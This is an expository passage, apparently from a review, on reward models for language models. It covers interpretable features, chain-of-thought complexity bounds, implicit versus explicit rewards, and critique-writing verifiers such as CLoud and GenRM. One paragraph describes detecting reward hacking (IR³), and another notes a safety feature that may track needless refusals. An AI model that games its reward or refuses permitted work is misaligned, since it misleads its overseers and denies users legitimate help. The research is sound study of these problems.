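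The researchers also raised the weight of one safety feature. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, and the other scores barely changed. Under the formula, changing $w_i$ affects only responses where feature $i$ is active, so the test shows that this feature is active mainly on the responses its label suggests.

Other labels fit less well. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line inviting further questions. Those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about tourists in a bar and advice to live frugally under an alias. GPT-4o wrote these labels from a sample of passages, and another reader might describe the same sample differently. In SARM, the layers beneath the frozen encoder also kept training, so they could learn to activate a feature for whatever helps predict preferences, whether or not it fits the feature's original meaning.

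### Testing features through the training data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to examine reward models that they had already trained, on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They looked for features with very different activity in chosen and rejected responses. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are feature $i$'s total activity in each group, its score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

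where the constant $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received full marks.

If those features capture what a reward model learns about safety from the data, the pairs in which they differ most should affect safety most. The researchers reversed the labels on the top 5% of such pairs and trained a new 1-billion-parameter reward model. Its safety accuracy on RewardBench fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its chat accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. Reversing a random 5% left safety at 92.8%. Reversing pairs chosen by the size of their reward gap lowered both, safety to 77.7% and chat to 57.5%. Discarding the 4% of pairs with the lowest feature scores improved safety slightly, to 94.2%.

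This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, since the features predicted the result of retraining. But it is evidence about the data, and a feature could mark the important pairs without affecting the original reward model's score. The study's direct test of whether a feature affects the score was small. Multiplying one feature's strength by five raised the scores of 20 chosen safety responses by an average of 1.04, and those of 20 chosen chat responses by an average of 0.02.

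Feature 11702 was more active in rejected responses, so the researchers listed it among the unsafe features, under the heading "harmful or unsafe content". But both GPT-4o and a human annotator described it as being about *avoiding* harm. In one example pair, the rejected response refuses to explain how to stab an enemy in a video game. The feature may well represent needless refusals, in which case the heading is nearly the opposite of its meaning.

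What activates a feature can also differ from what the feature does. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the language-model features with reliable descriptions of both. This is more of a problem for SAFER, where several layers lie between the features and the score, than for SARM, where a feature's weight gives its exact effect on the score.

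A related use is to search for over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a reward from how RLHF had changed a policy, split it into features, and looked for those whose contributions were unusually large on known hacked responses. These features ranked a hacked response above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time (AUC, where 50% is chance), compared with 58% to 79% for the proxy score alone. The method requires known examples of the hack.

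### When "good reasoning" means a finished answer

The danger of naming features by contrast is clearest in a study of mathematical reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's hidden states as the model processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs. They kept the features that differed between the two groups. Those features scored 0.79 on a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means perfectly separate ones, and could easily have been mislabelled as features of good reasoning.

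All 16,384 features together scored only 0.005, so the separation came from selecting features. A final answer appeared in a box in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward solutions were also longer and always closed their reasoning section. A classifier that used only length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70, and one that used word counts reached about 0.84. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features largely track whether the solution is complete.

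That may be a little too strong. The 0.70 varied a lot between test splits, and the word-count classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the formatting cues, so something else in the wording, perhaps the topic or even the reasoning, also separates the groups. Either way, the evidence doesn't support the label "good reasoning". The researchers applied this autoencoder to a language model, but SAFER also selects features by contrasting better and worse responses, so it could lead to the same mistake wherever the better ones share an irrelevant trait.

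### How much of the opacity comes from the scalar?

An ordinary scalar reward model's score can be broken down exactly. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the score is a sum of contributions from the layers' components, of which there are 64 in the models Nadaf examined. In one of Nadaf's swap tests, replacing the Skywork component that contributed most (5.60 points) had almost no effect on the score, while replacing a first-layer component that contributed little directly changed it by 30.31 points. Across three pairs per model, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three pairs is very few, but a mismatch is expected because later layers depend on early ones, and the sum counts only what each component adds directly, not how it changes the output of later layers.

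The breakdowns in ArmoRM and SARM both correctly list what went into the final sum, but they don't explain why the network predicted high helpfulness or activated a feature about ethics. SARM's features come after half of Llama's layers, and ArmoRM's attributes come after all of them.

The scalar output accounts for a fairly small part of why these models are hard to interpret. Collapsing 19 scores into one hides which attribute decided a comparison, but a developer can fix that by showing all 19. The "correctness" score was already displayed under its own name, and it was still misleading because the computation behind it favoured concise answers. A reward model that writes critiques uses the same kind of network, so its critiques need the same kind of test before anyone treats them as explanations of the score.

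## How much of the language model's ability does a scalar reward model use?

Critics also say that scalar reward models waste the language model they are built from. This can mean that the reward model has lost its language-modelling head, that it can't write down intermediate steps, that instructions can't change its criteria, or that extra computation doesn't improve its scores. Some of these claims are true by construction, and others depend on what the model has learned.

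### Which limits come from the design?

The standard design discards the language-modelling head, but this is a small part of the network. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the head has about 128,000 × 4,096 weights, or 525 million, which is less than 7% of the total. It takes experiments to tell whether the head held anything useful for scoring.

A scalar reward model also can't write intermediate steps, because it goes from response to score in one forward pass. How much this matters depends on how many steps the judgement needs.

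A scalar reward model could learn to follow instructions about how to score, because it reads whatever text comes before the response. A developer could add "prefer short answers" to the prompt, but whether the score would change accordingly depends on training. Ordinary preference data do little to teach this, because the prompts don't state the criteria that the labellers used. To make a scalar model steerable, a developer could have people label the same pair of responses under several written criteria and train on all of the labels.

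The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes most reward models' outputs as static and without support for inference-time scaling, which means getting better answers by using more computation on each question. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) made such scaling a design goal for DeepSeek-GRM. A single scalar model gives the same score every time it reads the same text, so averaging ten runs gains nothing. Combining several scalar models can help, however. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), Yang, Ding and colleagues combined three, and accuracy on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness rose from 73.4% to 76.8%. This approach is expensive because developers have to train each additional model.

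### What can one forward pass compute?

The theoretical case for writing intermediate steps comes from complexity theory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can and can't compute. Like a scalar reward model, the survey's single-pass classifier uses a linear layer to turn the last hidden state into one number. The classifier then answers yes or no depending on whether that number passes a threshold.

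The main results compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Circuits in the class TC⁰ have a fixed depth however long the input is, and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

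To show that a single-pass transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, researchers replace each layer with a small circuit that does the same calculation. A transformer has the same number of layers whatever the text's length, so the stacked circuits have a fixed depth. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages information across many tokens. The proof assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

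Writing lets a model get past this limit because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that without written steps, the network's depth limits how many calculations can happen one after another. With T written steps, that number rises to T. The table gives the main results for an input of length n, although the proofs make different assumptions about attention.

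| Number of written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Researchers widely conjecture that finding the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements is outside TC⁰. A model that writes the new order after each rearrangement only has to do one easy step at a time.

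Researchers generally believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but by August 2026 nobody had proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta do cite proofs that writing out steps makes transformers strictly more powerful. But all of these results concern problems whose inputs can be arbitrarily long, whereas a real reward model has a maximum input length.

A fixed depth may be plenty for inputs of that length. A network could combine neighbouring cup instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of following the instructions in order. A thousand instructions would take ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a 32-layer model could handle lists of about 65,000 instructions. A network might never learn this method in training, but the theory doesn't rule it out.

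Judging an answer can also take fewer sequential steps than producing one. If a response lists the order of the cups after every instruction, a reward model can check all the lines at once, because each check uses only one instruction and two neighbouring lines. But the reward model has to work out the answer itself if the response gives only the final order. The theory gives some reason to expect difficulty judging responses that give only the final answer to a long sequential problem. It doesn't show that predicting people's ordinary preferences, such as which of two emails is clearer, takes more than one pass.

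It also doesn't show that a model will make good use of the steps it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) notes this limit of its own results, which establish what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training will find that setting.

A model can also take the extra steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before answering. In theory, a looped transformer can perform any deterministic computation that a written chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. A reward head on such a network would remove the limit on sequential computation, but a human reader would still see only a number.

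### The base model still shapes the scores

Replacing the head leaves most of the pretrained network in place, and that network still influences the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* followed up the earlier contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" by giving the same ten reward models 54 versions of the "greatest thing ever" question, half asking for something good and half for something bad. It then compared how the models ranked words from a published psychological word list. The list separates words about agency, or individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), from words about communion, or relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

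On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so a fixed preference for certain words can't fully explain the difference. The effect was medium-sized. On the positive questions, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

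To find the source of the split, the researchers measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, without reward heads, were to answer with each of 82 nouns from the list. The same split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They also worked out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. In theory, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Working backwards, any two language models define a reward:

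$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Tokens that neither model would write can have extreme log-ratios, so the researchers weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With Gemma 2 2B as $\pi_1$ and Llama 3.2 3B as $\pi_2$, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a pair of asterisks. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried, which included Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters.

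The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Runs with different amounts of data suggested that offsetting the difference between the base models takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

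These training runs used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Training the whole network might remove the biases sooner, but the ten public reward models showed the same split, and their developers didn't all use the same training method.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a scalar reward model discards its language model. The reward heads were new and the training data contained only preferences, yet the scores reproduced a bias already present in the base models' next-token probabilities. But that doesn't show that the reward models also kept any ability to reason.

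### Does keeping the language-modelling head help?

If losing the head were the main problem, a reward model that kept it and used it should do better. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, came close to testing this directly. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit kind is the standard scalar model with a reward head. The implicit kind uses the score from DPO:

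$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before training. The implicit model keeps its language-modelling head, and its score comes entirely from token probabilities.

Earlier studies had found implicit models less accurate. One suggested reason was that raising an implicit model's score for a good response also makes the model more likely to write that response, and writing a good response can be much harder than recognising one.

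Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. It is easy to check a proposed route but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find one in a large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response was an invalid one. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the explicit model was right on 98.0% of test pairs and the implicit model on 99.3%. But when the researchers had the implicit model try to write a route for every network in the training and test sets, it produced no valid ones.

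So the implicit model had learned to recognise valid routes without learning to write them. The researchers also proved that, in general, an implicit model can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while its probability of writing a correct response rises by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct response could judge perfectly and still have a chance below three in a billion.

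**Why implicit models follow the wording.** Razin and colleagues' own explanation comes from working out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response. To simplify the mathematics, they hold the hidden states fixed and train only the final layer. For an explicit model, the change is then proportional to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}),$$

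where each $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a response. The new response gains if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states carry a lot of information about meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too.

For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. If the chosen response is "yes", training raises the probability of "yes". Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, other tokens lose probability, and one of them may be "sure", which means the same thing. In a simplified case with one-token responses, the researchers proved that an implicit model gives equal scores to any two tokens missing from its training data, so its accuracy in comparing them is 50%.

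They then trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using a few fixed phrases such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". Both reached 100% accuracy on those phrases. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to about 2%. Accuracy that far below 50% means training had lowered the scores of paraphrased agreement relative to paraphrased disagreement.

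**Results on ordinary preference data.** The researchers repeated the comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this time training every weight. They used either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. They also tested a direct "Yes"-token verifier like GenRM's. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Reward head | "Yes" token | Implicit |
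|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The implicit models were worse on both similar and reworded chat, as the theory predicts. Two alternative explanations failed in tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gap remained both when the researchers dropped $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the implicit score and when they gave the explicit model the hidden states from the whole response instead of only the last one.

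But the implicit models did better than the explicit ones when they moved from chat to mathematics and code. Much of that lead comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit models scored 73.7% and the explicit models 51.3%. *reWordBench* showed that scores on those pairs can depend heavily on formatting, which also affects the fifth row of the table. However, the implicit models also led on code, by 83.0% to 75.4%, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why.

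**Why "Yes" behaves like a reward head.** The "Yes"-token model keeps the language-modelling head, but its results are much closer to the explicit model's than to the implicit one's. The algebra makes this unsurprising. If $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the head's weights for the two tokens, and $h$ is the hidden state after the model has read the response and the question about it, then

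$$\log \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h.$$

The right-hand side is a linear reward head. Unlike the usual one, it starts from weights the language model has already learned, and its input is a hidden state that comes after an explicit question.

Using a language model's token probabilities is therefore not an advantage in itself. The probability of a verdict after the whole response works much like an ordinary reward head. Scoring by the probability of the response's own tokens makes the score depend on the response's wording. Razin and colleagues ran the "Yes" model without written reasoning, so we can't tell from their results whether it would help to have the model write a check of the response before its verdict.

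### Preserving the ability to write during training

Yang and colleagues kept the language-modelling head for a different purpose. They worried that early training would distort useful features in the hidden states while the randomly initialised reward head was still learning. Their model therefore has both heads on the same hidden states, and its loss combines two objectives:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big)$$

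The training loss has two parts, and the weight α sets the balance between them. The first is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second falls as the model becomes more likely to write the chosen response, so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing. Scoring needs only the reward head, so it still takes one forward pass.

The table shows accuracy for reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The last two columns show accuracy on tests whose prompts and responses differ from the training data.

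| Training pairs | Model | Similar data | Helpful, honest and harmless | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Only a new head trained | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Training only a new head gave the worst results, so the pretrained hidden states weren't enough alone. Standard training improved the hidden states, and adding the text loss improved them further, mostly on unfamiliar data. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a linear head, adding the text loss raised the RewardBench score from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 training pairs, but only from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000.

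The text loss also reduced over-optimisation. In best-of-N with up to 405 responses, the 7-billion-parameter model with the text loss reached an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the standard model. Under PPO, the standard models' gold scores soon began to fall while their own rewards kept rising, whereas gold scores for the models with the text loss rose. But the gold evaluator also labelled the training data for these tests, so the results measure robustness as judged by one artificial evaluator rather than by people.

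These are 2024 models, and current scalar models score much higher on RewardBench. The experiment is still useful because it separates the effect of training on the hidden states from the effect of scoring without writing first, which critics often combine. Part of the loss in accuracy on unfamiliar data came from how training changed the hidden states, and Yang and colleagues reduced it without having the model write anything before scoring.

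Preserving more of the base model may also preserve its biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports a striking difference on agency and communion words between the Gemma and Llama versions of Yang and colleagues' models, even after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That is about six times as many as it took to offset the difference in the paper's own models. The two sets of models differed in other ways, so the text loss is only a plausible cause of the remaining difference.

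### Reading a reward from the model's own logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that a language model already contains a reward model, which developers can extract without preference training. They show that ordinary next-token training solves one version of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from examples of expert behaviour. The model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, can therefore serve as estimates of the future reward from writing each token.

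Let $V(s)$ be the total future value that the logits assign to a text $s$. The reward for adding token $a$, which turns $s$ into $s'$, is

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

Here α is a scaling constant, unrelated to the α in Yang and colleagues' loss. Adding up the rewards for a whole response makes every $V$ cancel except the first:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

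$V(x)$ cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, like the prompt-specific constant $C(x)$ discussed earlier. The extracted reward therefore ranks those responses by how likely the model is to write them.

Li and colleagues report that this reward beat prompted language-model judges and could beat reward models trained on preferences. They also prove an error bound, but it assumes that the training text came from an expert who was nearly optimal under the true reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* also lists this assumption. The assumption is strong for web text, where a common misconception may be more likely than the correct answer.

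The bound is weak for responses of normal length. It limits the error in the predicted preference to $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any context. With $\alpha = 1$ and 500 tokens, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0004. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the bound would be 25, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

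Total log-probability also penalizes longer responses, because every token lowers it. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 scores −13.9, higher than the −21.1 of a 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9. The derivation avoids this by assuming that all responses have the same length after padding.

Li and colleagues also present the "Yes"-token verifier as a special case of their reward. But the verifier's prompt includes the answer under review, so the term $V(x)$ differs between two answers and no longer cancels. Their error bound covers pairs of responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't apply to this comparison.

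*LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on rewards of this kind, warns that they "prioritize statistical likelihood over logical truth" and can hide errors that accumulate through a chain of reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues similarly say that confidence measures based on token probabilities are often miscalibrated. They instead look for signs of correctness in the hidden states, which are also the input to an ordinary reward head.

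## How does a reward model write a critique before scoring?

Language models could write judgements before anyone trained a reward model to do so. In LLM-as-a-judge, a developer prompts an ordinary language model to assess a response and give a verdict. These judges gave reasons that people could read, but in 2024 they were generally less accurate than trained scalar reward models.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) describes an intermediate design in which one model writes a critique of each response and a separate scalar reward model reads both. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the accuracy of reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 35-billion-parameter Command model. Critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model lowered the accuracy of the Llama-based reward model. Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of preference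 data, did well without critiques. The design also requires a second model to write a critique for every response being scored.

In August 2024, two groups published reward models that write critiques before scoring. Ankner and colleagues designed CLoud (Critique-out-Loud) to judge responses of all kinds. Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed GenRM to check solutions to problems with a definite answer, mostly in mathematics. Both models write the critique with the language-modelling head, but they turn it into a score in different ways.

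### CLoud: a reward head that reads the critique

CLoud has two heads on one network. The language-modelling head writes a critique $z$ of the response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the reward head then computes the score $r(x,y,z)$.

Training requires a critique of every response in the preference data. Half the prompts came from a general dataset and half from a reasoning dataset. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the model that had chosen the better response in each pair, also wrote the critiques. Its instructions asked how helpful, relevant and concise the response was, and told it not to give a numerical score. It saw one response at a time, without the label. Training then has three stages:

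1. The network and its language-modelling head learn to write critiques by imitating those of the 405-billion-parameter model.
2. The trained network writes its own critique of every response, and the researchers substitute these for the larger model's critiques.
3. The researchers add a reward head and train the whole model on the new dataset.

The loss in the third stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z_c) - r(x,y_r,z_r)\big) - \lambda\big(\log p(z_c \mid x,y_c) + \log p(z_r \mid x,y_r)\big),$$

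where $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the model's own critiques of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with critiques added to the input, so CLoud's scores have no natural zero point either. The second term preserves the model's ability to write critiques while it learns to score. The best value of λ was 1.25 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

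The preference labels train the model to score a response given a critique, but they provide no signal about which critiques are good. By the third stage the critiques are fixed text, and the second term trains the model to reproduce all of them, including any that praise a bad response.

In one example from the paper, the task is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. One response correctly gives −2, and the other gives −1 because of a sign error. The 8-billion-parameter model's critique of the wrong response recommends checking the answer but also describes −1 as the only valid solution, although twice the reciprocal of −1 is −2, and one less than that is −3. The correct response still scored higher, at 0.0027 compared with −0.0149. The reward head had access to both the response and the critique, so its scores may reflect the error itself or the critique's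 slightly cooler tone. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap to a preference of only 50.4% for the correct response.

Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with scalar reward models trained from the same base models on the same preference pairs. CLoud's accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 percentage points higher than the scalar model's at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. CLoud scored higher in all four categories, and the small CLoud model scored higher than the large scalar one on chat and safety.

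"Critique-out-Loud Reward Models" also tests best-of-N on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark meant to reflect demanding real requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the candidate responses, and the 405-billion-parameter model compared each selected response with one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 16 candidates, the win rate of CLoud's selections was 1.84 points higher than the scalar model's at the smaller size and 0.89 points higher at the larger. These gains are much smaller than the gains in accuracy.

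To see whether the second stage was necessary, the researchers trained the reward head on the larger model's critiques instead. At test time, the model still scored responses using critiques it had written itself. The table shows differences in percentage points, and the last row is the sum of the first two.

| Comparison | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best-of-16, 8B | Best-of-16, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
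| CLoud against scalar model | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| CLoud without stage 2 against full CLoud | −5.60 | −3.03 | −3.31 | −1.56 |
| CLoud without stage 2 against scalar model | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

Without the second stage, CLoud did worse than a model that wrote nothing in three of the four comparisons. Ankner and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the critiques in training and those at test time. Praise from a 405-billion-parameter model is probably a better sign of a good response than praise from an 8-billion-parameter one, so a reward head trained on the larger model's critiques would give too much weight to the smaller model's praise. The drop is also fairly good evidence that the reward head uses the critiques, since a head that ignored them would have done about as well either way.

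### GenRM: the probability of "Yes"

GenRM scores a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ by the probability of "Yes" after a question $q$, which asks whether the answer is correct. Developers train the direct version with the ordinary next-token loss to answer "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. Its score is

$$s_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, q)$$

In GenRM-CoT, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's critique $z$ comes before the question:

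$$s_{\text{CoT}}(x,y) = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, z, q)$$

GenRM-CoT is trained on critiques, each followed by the correct verdict. The loss covers every token, so a 300-token critique contributes 300 terms and the verdict contributes one. Most of the training signal therefore trains the model to write critiques.

A program wrote error-free critiques for two of the tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting a list alphabetically. For GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems, the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the critiques.

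One easy way to get critiques is to ask a model to verify solutions and keep the critiques that reach the right verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that these were often poor, because a model can reach the right verdict half the time by guessing. They therefore showed Gemini a reference solution that reached the correct answer and told it to use this to find any wrong step. They discarded critiques with the wrong verdict, and they discarded every critique of a solution unless more than half of the verdicts agreed with an automatic answer checker. Verifiers trained on critiques written with a reference solution performed significantly better than those trained on critiques written without one.

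The verifier never receives a reference solution. The critiques it is trained on often give an "expected answer" for a step, and the trained verifier writes expected answers too. It has to work these out itself, so in practice it partly solves the problem again and compares the results.

In one GSM8K problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for buying them together. The question is how much he saves.

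The proposed solution takes 20% off $10 to get $8 for the bundle, then adds $10 for Netflix to get $18, which would save Tim $42. The arithmetic is right, but the solution overlooks the word "each". Two services at $10 each cost $20, or $16 after the discount, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

The scalar verifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT's critique accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, where it calculates the bundle's price as $16. Its verdict is "No", and the average score over many critiques was 0.0015. A reader can check this critique against the problem, and a developer could use it to find the faulty step.

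The paper's other examples also favour GenRM-CoT, but Zhang and colleagues chose some of them to illustrate its strengths, so the examples don't show how often it catches such errors. Its critiques aren't always sound. In a problem about a "buy two, get one free" offer on ice cream, GenRM-CoT calculates that the customer gets six scoops but then gives the expected answer as four. It still correctly rejects a solution with the answer three.

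**Learning to solve and verify together.** Because verification is just more text to predict, one model can learn to write solutions and check them with the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}$$

The second term is the next-token loss on correct solutions. Adding it improved verification on every task, for both the direct version and GenRM-CoT, although too much weight on solving made verification worse. The weight λ was 1/4 for school mathematics and 1/3 for the word tasks. Training on critiques also made the model better at writing correct solutions, especially on the word tasks, whose critiques contained no mistakes. CLoud's separate reward head doesn't rule out such training, but the head is trained with a different kind of loss from the one used for writing.

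The paper's abstract reports that GenRM raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 37.9% to 53.5% on a test of abstract algebra. The lower figures are for a single solution with no verifier. A scalar verifier also improves on them, as the paper's results on four mathematics tests show. The verifiers were trained only on school mathematics and chose among Gemini's solutions.

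| Test | No verifier | Scalar verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

On abstract algebra, the scalar verifier accounted for 12.1 points of the 15.6-point improvement, and GenRM-CoT added the other 3.5. GenRM-CoT's advantage was larger on the harder tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result while choosing from only five solutions. On the word tasks, it came close to a perfect verifier, though it had learned from perfect critiques.

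The direct version did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a "Yes" probability works much like a reward head. The direct version was also trained to write correct solutions, so neither that training nor the "Yes" probability can explain much of GenRM-CoT's lead, which must come mostly from the critiques. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from training on critiques and how much from writing one before each verdict.

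GenRM-CoT, which used Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, also did better than the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as a judge. Both wrote out their reasoning and used 32 critiques, so writing first isn't enough to make a good verifier without training.

GenRM has no equivalent of CLoud's second stage, so it is trained to give a verdict after Gemini's critiques but at test time gives one after its own. Ankner and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch hurt performance, but it may matter less for GenRM, because its critiques usually mark individual steps as right or wrong and the verdict tends to follow from the text. CLoud's critiques mix praise with suggestions, which the reward head has to convert into a score.

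### Averaging over several critiques

Both models can write a different critique each time they read the same response. They can therefore use extra computation by sampling several critiques and averaging the scores. For GenRM-CoT with $K$ critiques, the score is

$$s_K(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, z_i, q).$$

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but the formula averages probabilities instead of counting votes. They normally use 32 critiques, so a single critique that ended in a confident "Yes" would add about 1/32, or 0.031, to the average. The streaming solution scored only 0.0015, and therefore none of its critiques ended in a confident "Yes".

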